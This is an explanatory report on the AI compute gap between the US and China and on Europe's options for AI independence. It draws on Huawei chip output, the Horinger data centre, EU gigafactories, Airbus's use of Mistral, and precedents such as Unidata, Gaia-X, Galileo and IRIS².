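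Moonshot, a Chinese developer, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects each release to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the sources said the new rule could delay it until at least early 2027.

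The sources are anonymous, and companies that want looser controls have a reason to describe the damage as severe. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened yet. Still, no Chinese supplier can quickly replace what these companies were renting.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. With four times as many chips, each seven times as powerful, Nvidia would produce 28 times as much total computing power as Huawei, which the study rounds to 25.

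Nvidia's B300 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. If most of Nvidia's 6 million chips are that powerful, Huawei's output this year is equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s. That is less than Chinese companies were renting abroad, so the November rule could deprive them of more compute than Huawei adds in a year.

The main problem is manufacturing. Huawei's chips come from the Chinese company SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and so can't fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC. Somala and Bye don't expect China to have its own version of those machines until after 2030. Huawei can make its chips larger, but larger chips cost more and have more defects. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, though not in its AI chips until 2030.

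Another approach is to connect more chips. Nvidia links 72 of them in a rack so that they work almost like a single machine, while Huawei plans systems of 8,192. This partly makes up for each chip's weakness, but data takes longer to travel between distant chips. Overall, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

China's AI chip production may also depend on foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can give Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying these figures shows that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets from Chinese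 factories, it would reach about 11 per cent.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Cottier and Bye also looked for vapour above the cooling towers and for moving fans, which suggest that a building is in use.

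They combined this with Huawei's estimated sales and concluded that the Horinger site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

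China has plenty of electricity and can put up data centers quickly, but it is short of good chips to put in them. At Huawei's Horinger site, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the site so far at $6.4 billion and projects that its computing capacity will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

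### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and they trail the best American models by some months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop copying.

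These models run partly on Chinese chips. Running a trained model takes far less coordination between chips than training it, so weaker chips can be enough. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

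It is much harder to find out which chips Chinese developers train on. News reports have often said that DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips, but the company hasn't confirmed this in its technical reports. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that had documented training on Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to examine whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible, along with claims in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder.

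Software is another reason to prefer Nvidia. Engineers have used its CUDA programming tools for years, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Epoch expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them. Even Zhipu, which has experience with Huawei's chips, now faces a delay because of American limits on compute.

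Chinese developers have also depended on American models for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a more capable one. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking it. A source told The Business Times that their safeguards partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, which Z.AI designed with about 3 trillion parameters. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times the size. If that is right, the restrictions are also pushing Chinese companies to use their compute more efficiently.

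Open weights protect users outside China against a cut-off. A European company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own machines, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. The company would still have to trust a model it didn't train. It would also need a newer one within a year or so to keep up, and the Chinese developer could stop publishing its weights at any time.

### Europe's gigafactories

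The French company Mistral is the only European AI developer that comes close to competing with the leaders. It makes a chatbot called Le Chat and runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU at its campus in Paris. But it hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). In a June 2026 report, the European Commission said it expected European companies and public authorities to keep relying on American AI. It found that the five largest cloud providers in the EU were all American, and warned that they could interrupt critical services or expose data to foreign governments.

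The Commission's biggest response is a plan for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Companies have been able to bid for them since 30 July 2026. These are the sums involved:

| Source of money | Amount | Status when bidding opened |
|---|---|---|
| EU and national governments | €10 billion | About €1 billion committed |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |
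| Total | €30 billion | About 3 per cent committed |

Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the €10 billion includes matching funds from member states. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the amount committed. At that point, nobody had spent money on construction because the Commission had not yet chosen who would build the gigafactories. Galileo's backers also counted on private investors, who never paid their share.

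If the money arrives, the sites will be useful. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as good as Nvidia's B300 would have the compute of 250,000 H100s, about three times what Horinger has now and a little over a fifth of what Colossus 2 has. All seven together would have about one and a half times as much as Colossus 2 in late 2026. But the average budget of €4.3 billion per site looks tight, because Horinger has cost more than that with weaker chips.

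Stan reports that the chips will be American because no European company makes anything comparable. A gigafactory would protect its users if an American cloud company closed their accounts, but its owner would need the US government's permission every time it wanted newer chips. Electricity, a continuing expense for any data centre, also costs two or three times as much in Europe as in the United States and China, according to the Commission's report.

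European law has so far done little to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach that target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's own cloud and computing capacity, but Parliament and national governments have to agree on a text before it can take effect.

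### Airbus buys European AI

Some large companies are already adopting European AI, before the gigafactories are ready. On 28 May 2026 Airbus (2026) announced that it would buy licences for all of Mistral's AI products. It plans to use them to write technical documents, help engineers design parts and investigate cyberattacks, and may also use them on board aircraft to recognise objects. Airbus can run the models on its own computers, so a dispute with a cloud company wouldn't stop them. It also gets some influence over what Mistral develops next, which OpenAI would be unlikely to give it.

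In July Airbus chose the French cloud company Scaleway to host sensitive design, manufacturing and defence software. Airbus had compared suppliers on more than 150 technical and legal requirements, including protection from foreign laws and from what its digital chief, Catherine Jestin, called "the kill switch" (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*). Mistral's models already ran on Scaleway's computers, which made the choice easier.

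Airbus will move about 70 critical applications to Scaleway by the end of 2028, and might move as many as 900 over five or six years. It hasn't said how much it will pay. The contract protects those applications if an American cloud company cuts Airbus off. But Scaleway uses Nvidia chips for AI. If it lost access to new ones, its existing machines would keep running while its competitors moved on to better chips.

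## Whether the earlier projects are a guide for AI

Airbus overtook Boeing, and billions of phones can now use Galileo or BeiDou. Europeans who want an alternative to American AI often cite Airbus as evidence that governments can build one. To promise a real competitor to the American companies, they need five claims to be true:

1. The country that leads in AI may cut off foreign users.
2. A good enough substitute would protect those users.
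3. Public money can support the substitute until it competes.
4. The leader's product changes slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up.
5. The newcomer can get the parts and tools it needs.

### The case for an "Airbus for AI"

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, proposed an "Airbus for AI" in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, 2025). Governments would help pay for large European AI models, and a company would run them commercially. Coyle thinks a few countries could start quickly, because many already have public computing centres and several European laboratories have released their own models. Governments could also give the company tax breaks, let it use public data that American firms can't get, and promise to buy its products. She adds that American models increasingly reflect an American view of the world, so a European one would have cultural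 value too.

Three months later, Kilcoyne rejected the comparison in *Why the Airbus Model Won't Work for European Digital Policy*. He points out that aircraft change slowly and that safety rules keep newcomers out, while chipmakers introduce a new manufacturing process every 18 to 24 months and programmers can change software in minutes. Airbus took more than two decades to become steadily profitable. He also thinks shutting out American digital services would damage the whole European economy and help China. He would prefer Europe to remove barriers to private competition and specialise in work that complements American strengths.

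Kilcoyne wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington. The foundation's donors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would lose business to a successful European alternative. Coyle works for a university, and Social Europe asks its readers for donations. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published Nouveau's study of Airbus and other joint projects in September 2026, gets money from its members, which include regulators and American and European technology companies. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show who is right.

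### Cut-offs and substitutes

The danger of a cut-off is better documented for AI than it was for navigation when Europe approved Galileo. The United States had never turned off GPS for Europe, but it has made Anthropic withdraw a leading model for nineteen days and has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022.

A substitute protects people best if they can switch to it without anyone else's agreement. When Galileo failed in 2019, phones could still find their position because they also used GPS. Mir cards relied on Turkish banks agreeing to take them, and stopped working in Turkey when the banks no longer did. AI models are closer to navigation in this respect. A company can send its requests to a second model without persuading its customers or its bank to do the same, though it has to test that its software still works with that model's answers.

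The substitute also has to be ready in advance. Russian shops could still take Visa cards in March 2022 because a Russian company had been processing those payments for seven years. A company that has downloaded an AI model but never used it has much weaker protection.

### Paying until the substitute competes

A government that lends money to develop an aircraft can wait years to be repaid, because a successful design sells for about twenty years. AI models go out of date much sooner. Suppose a developer has to repay a €900 million government loan from sales of its model. It would need to set aside €90 million a year if the model sold for ten years, but the whole €900 million in a single year if customers moved to a newer model after the first.

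The example exaggerates the problem, because a developer keeps its engineers, data and computers when a model becomes outdated. Airbus similarly used what it learned from the A300, which lost money, to build the A320. Coyle calls the A300 a major breakthrough, but Airbus only became a large company with the A320. Her AI company would probably need public money for several models before anyone knew whether it could compete.

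It would also face competitors with far more to spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is roughly $2 billion a day. At $1.14 to the euro, European and Chinese projects compare with it as follows:

| Project | Cost | Days of the four companies' spending |
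|---|---|---|
| Expanding BeiDou worldwide, estimated in 2014 | $8 billion | 4 |
| IRIS², Europe's planned communications satellites | €15.6 billion | 9 |
| Galileo, to the end of 2026 | About €19 billion | 11 |
| Seven AI gigafactories, if the money arrives | €30 billion | 17 |

Not all of the $740 billion is for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. The BeiDou estimate is old and partly a forecast, but even in today's prices it would equal less than a week of this spending. The four companies also serve customers worldwide, and Europe wouldn't need that much capacity for itself.

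A European AI company would start with a small fraction of its competitors' computing power, and the earlier challengers didn't face a gap like this. Baldwin and Krugman used the same initial cost for an Airbus A300 as for a Boeing 767, and China spent about as much on BeiDou as other governments spent on their navigation systems. Public money helped those projects survive years without profit, but it would have to do much more for a European AI company.

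### Catching a leader that keeps moving

Kilcoyne is most persuasive about speed. Galileo took 17 years from the decision to build it to its first service. The Chinese developer Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. At that rate, it would release 34 before a European project that took as long as Galileo released its first.

But he also writes that companies can win or lose the lead in digital markets within months, which counts against his conclusion. If the lead changes that often, a newcomer gets many chances, whereas Airbus had very few because established manufacturers rarely launch new designs.

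His claim that software has very low barriers to entry doesn't fit leading AI models either, since training one takes tens of thousands of chips. AI combines the high initial cost of an airliner with the short life of software, and the two together are harder for a newcomer than either alone.

Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the best American models. Ideas spread faster in AI than in aircraft manufacturing. Researchers publish their methods, and a developer can train its own model partly on the answers of a better one, which has no equivalent in building jet engines. So a follower can stay fairly close, though the Chinese companies haven't shown that it can overtake the leader.

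### Getting the chips

Airbus could buy American engines because General Electric wanted the business and the US government didn't want to stop the sales. Nvidia has the same reason to sell chips to European data centres, and it would lobby against losing those customers. European AI developers are therefore in a position more like Airbus's in the 1970s than like that of the Russian MC-21's manufacturer. China is much worse off because it can't buy or rent as many advanced chips as it wants.

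But a developer needs new chips much sooner than an airline needs new engines. Without them, the developer would soon struggle to match the models that competitors train on faster machines.

### How Europe failed to compete with IBM

People remember Airbus better than Unidata, a computer company that the French and German governments also supported. France began paying for its own computer industry in 1966, after Washington refused to let the French atomic energy agency buy a powerful American machine. The founders of Airbus had not suffered such a cut-off. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the programme's archives, describes how the French state hoped to create an ordinary industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

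The main French computer company, CII, founded Unidata with Siemens and Philips in 1973. The press called it Europe's answer to "the American challenge" (Hilger, 2008, *The European Enterprise as a "Fortress"*). Two years later CII turned to Honeywell Bull, the French branch of an American competitor, and Unidata broke up. The columnist Grosch, in *Checkup Time III*, blamed the world economic slump, the decline of Gaullism and Siemens's dominance of the partnership. He estimated that the French government had contributed hundreds of millions of dollars to CII.

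Peter Hall, a former executive of the British computer maker ICL, argued in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005) that Europe succeeded in aircraft but failed in computers because voters understood aircraft and were proud of them. In his view, this let politicians spend a lot on Airbus, while few people saw the importance of computers until it was too late.

Judging by Hall's own figures, money was not the whole problem. France gave its computer industry £139 million between 1966 and 1975, and Germany gave £365 million between 1967 and 1975, while Britain gave only £31 million over a similar period. Hall doubted that the extra money helped the French and Germans do any better than the British, and IBM's market share was roughly the same at the end of the period as at the start.

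IBM's size gave it a large advantage. Virgilio Pasquali, another former ICL executive, recalled that his company had to compete with IBM's whole range of computers even though the company's total revenue was smaller than IBM's research budget. Customers were also reluctant to change manufacturers, because their programs wouldn't run on another company's machines.

Working together might have reduced the difference in size, but subsidies sometimes hindered it. In July 1971 engineers from ICL and CII agreed on the outline of a joint range of computers. The French government then approved more money for CII, and CII withdrew from the agreement. David Talbot, who had worked for both ICL and the European Commission, thought successful partnerships need trust and compromise, and that companies in a fast-moving market find both difficult.

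ICL did better when it stopped trying to make everything itself. In 1981 its new chief executive, Robb Wilmot, cancelled the company's own advanced chips. "Even if we become competitive, we will only be competitive for a microsecond," he said. ICL bought Fujitsu's chips instead, and its large computers became very profitable. Buying the hardest part from abroad saved the business, as it had helped Airbus, but by 1990 Fujitsu owned ICL.

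Computing is the precedent most like AI. European companies faced an American leader with much more money, and products quickly went out of date. But politicians now take AI very seriously, so a new project is less likely to fail for the reason Hall gave.

### What became of Gaia-X

Kilcoyne cites Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project, as evidence against the Airbus model. The project has disappointed many people. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness described the results of Gaia-X and similar alliances as "minimal so far", in a passage quoted by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISST.

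But its organisers had rejected the Airbus model. They planned to connect many cloud companies through common rules instead of merging them into one, as Weiss and Sprenger explained in *A European ecosystem for creating value from data* on the project's website. The organisers expected a single European giant to lose to the Americans in the mass market and neglect the special needs of smaller industries. They also welcomed American and Chinese companies.

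Francesco Bonfiglio, a former chief executive of Gaia-X, told the AI Now Institute that Gaia-X's members never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted a European competitor to Amazon, others wanted limits on American companies, and others wanted compulsory standards. Competition law obliged the association to admit American companies, and Microsoft and Amazon joined. Bonfiglio still thinks admitting them was right, but he says lobbyists inside and outside the association weakened its requirements.

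Bonfiglio also says that European companies' share of the cloud market fell from 26 per cent in 2017 to 10 per cent in 2020. Gaia-X began only in 2020, so it can't have caused that fall, but it hasn't produced the European alternative that many politicians wanted. If he could start again, he would set up a company to sell cloud services alongside the body that writes the rules, which would be closer to Airbus than what Gaia-X tried.

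Gaia-X (2026) now works mainly on digital credentials and shared rules for exchanging data. It also awards labels to cloud companies that meet its standards. According to ITdaily's *Will Gaia-X season 2, starring sovereignty and trust, attract more viewers?*, Gaia-X hopes its top label will help European companies win demanding customers such as Airbus and the French electricity company EDF.

### IRIS² grows before its first launch

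The European Union is also building IRIS², a satellite network for secure government communications. It wants an alternative to SpaceX's Starlink network. In December 2024 the Commission signed a contract with SpaceRISE, a group of three European satellite operators, and in August 2026 the two sides agreed to enlarge the network:

| | Plan in December 2024 | Plan in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 290 | 348 |
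| Cost | €10.55 billion | €15.6 billion |
| First launches | | 2029 |
| First services | 2030 | 2030 |

The cost of IRIS² has risen by almost half and the number of satellites by a fifth. The earlier figures come from European Spaceflight's *IRIS2 Gets Green Light With More Money and More Satellites*, and the new cost from Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites*. According to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026), the extra money will also pay for stronger security and faster deployment.

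SpaceRISE is paying €4 billion, about a quarter of the total, according to *Europe is increasing the size and cost of the IRIS² constellation*. For Galileo, ministers wanted companies to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deployment. The smaller share is more realistic, because satellite operators already have customers who pay for communications. The Polish government is adding €656 million, Hungary's €500 million and Spain's up to €2 billion.

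Manufacturers now have contracts to build the satellites. The Belgian company Aerospacelab will make 264 for €2.4 billion, and Airbus is due to deliver the first 66 military ones in 2029 (Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026)). The German company OHB will make 18 for a higher orbit for almost €1 billion (Aviation Week's *OHB Secures €1 Billion Deal For 18 IRIS² MEO Satellites*).

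It is too early to call IRIS², the European Union's planned satellite network, a success or a failure. Starlink already has 10,772 satellites, about 31 times as many as Europe plans, according to the Belfer Center's *Europe's Falcon Moment*. Launching the European satellites may also be difficult, since Europe made only seven successful orbital launches in 2025, compared with 179 by the United States. But the Union doesn't need to match Starlink to keep its governments and emergency services connected.

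### Applying Nouveau's four conditions

Nouveau compares Airbus with Unidata, Gaia-X, Galileo and IRIS², so her study avoids drawing lessons only from projects that worked. Her four conditions concern the partners' other options, what each partner contributes, the governments' power over demand and the sharing of benefits. The entries below apply them using the history of each project, with a European AI company added:

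| Project | Other options | Partners' contributions | Government demand | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Weak national manufacturers | Different parts of the aircraft | State-owned airlines | Work in each country |
| Unidata | An American partner for CII | Three companies that all made computers | Strong, but mostly for national companies | Complaints that Siemens dominated |
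| Gaia-X | American clouds | Many competing companies | Weak, with no compulsory standard | Unclear |
| Galileo | GPS, free of charge | Mostly competing space companies | Strong for satellites | Long quarrels over sites and contracts |
| IRIS² | Starlink and national networks | Operators and manufacturers | Strong | Contracts in several countries |
| European AI company | American and Chinese models | Laboratories with similar skills | Strong only in public services | Undecided |

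Galileo shows that a project can work without meeting all four conditions. Europeans could already use GPS for free. The University of Montpellier's *Coopetition* notes that Airbus, Thales Alenia Space and OHB competed with each other in some markets but cooperated on Galileo. Governments were paying for the satellites, so the three companies didn't have to find other buyers.

An AI company would look more like Unidata than Airbus on most of these points. Its partners would bring similar skills, and they could easily buy American models or download Chinese ones. Governments could buy its services for schools, hospitals and armies, but most potential customers are private companies that will choose whatever works best. Coyle's proposal depends on the company being both independent and competitive, and Nouveau warns that greater independence doesn't automatically make a European company more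 competitive.

### Settling for continuity

Europe may not need an AI company as good as the American leaders, because many users would only need a service that keeps working if American access were cut off. Open-weight models make this much cheaper than it was in the earlier industries. A government that wanted its own navigation signal had to build satellites, but it can download an AI model that a Chinese company has already paid to train and spend its own money on computers to run it.

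Huawei's Horinger data centre has cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, which works out to roughly $79,000 per H100. At that rate, enough compute to run a modest service, about 760 H100s, would cost around $60 million. Serving a whole country would take many times more, as well as electricity and staff, but the country wouldn't have to pay to train the model.

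Airbus is already buying this kind of protection for its own business. It keeps its most sensitive work under European control and otherwise balances control against getting the best technology (Airbus, 2026). Its contract with Scaleway adds to its existing cloud services rather than replacing them all (InfoQ, 2026). This is a much smaller ambition than building an "Airbus for AI", and it doesn't depend on catching up with the leader.

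### What a lag of months could cost

How much protection an older model gives depends on the task. If the best model a European company can run for itself is nine months behind the American leaders, the lag does little harm when the company uses it to translate maintenance manuals, because the model translates as well as it ever did. Similarly, a driver who knows a car's position to within five metres loses nothing if someone else's receiver is accurate to within one.

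In other work, people use AI against each other. A bank becomes less safe when an attacker gets a newer model that can find flaws the bank's model misses, even though the bank's model hasn't changed. Armies could have the same problem, and so could companies competing to develop the same drug.

The lag could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. Suppose this makes the leader progress s times as fast as the follower, whose own pace stays the same. If the leader starts nine months ahead, then after t years its lead, measured in months of the follower's progress, is

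9 + 12(s − 1)t

If the leader moves twice as fast as the follower (s = 2), a nine-month gap grows to 21 months after one year and 33 after two. If both double their pace at once, the gap stays at nine months of progress at the old pace, and the follower can cover it in four and a half months.

Followers would get some of the same help, because they can use open-weight models in their own research and learn from what the leaders publish. But running thousands of AI researchers at once takes a lot of chips, and American companies have far more chips. The leaders may also keep their best models to themselves for a while, so followers could underestimate how far behind they are.

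The closest parallel in the earlier projects is the learning curve in aircraft manufacturing. The savings from experience shrank as output grew, and newcomers had a chance when an established company introduced a new design. Nobody knows whether AI research will slow down in the same way. If it doesn't, a country that settles for an older model will have a backup that still works but becomes less useful each year against people with newer models.
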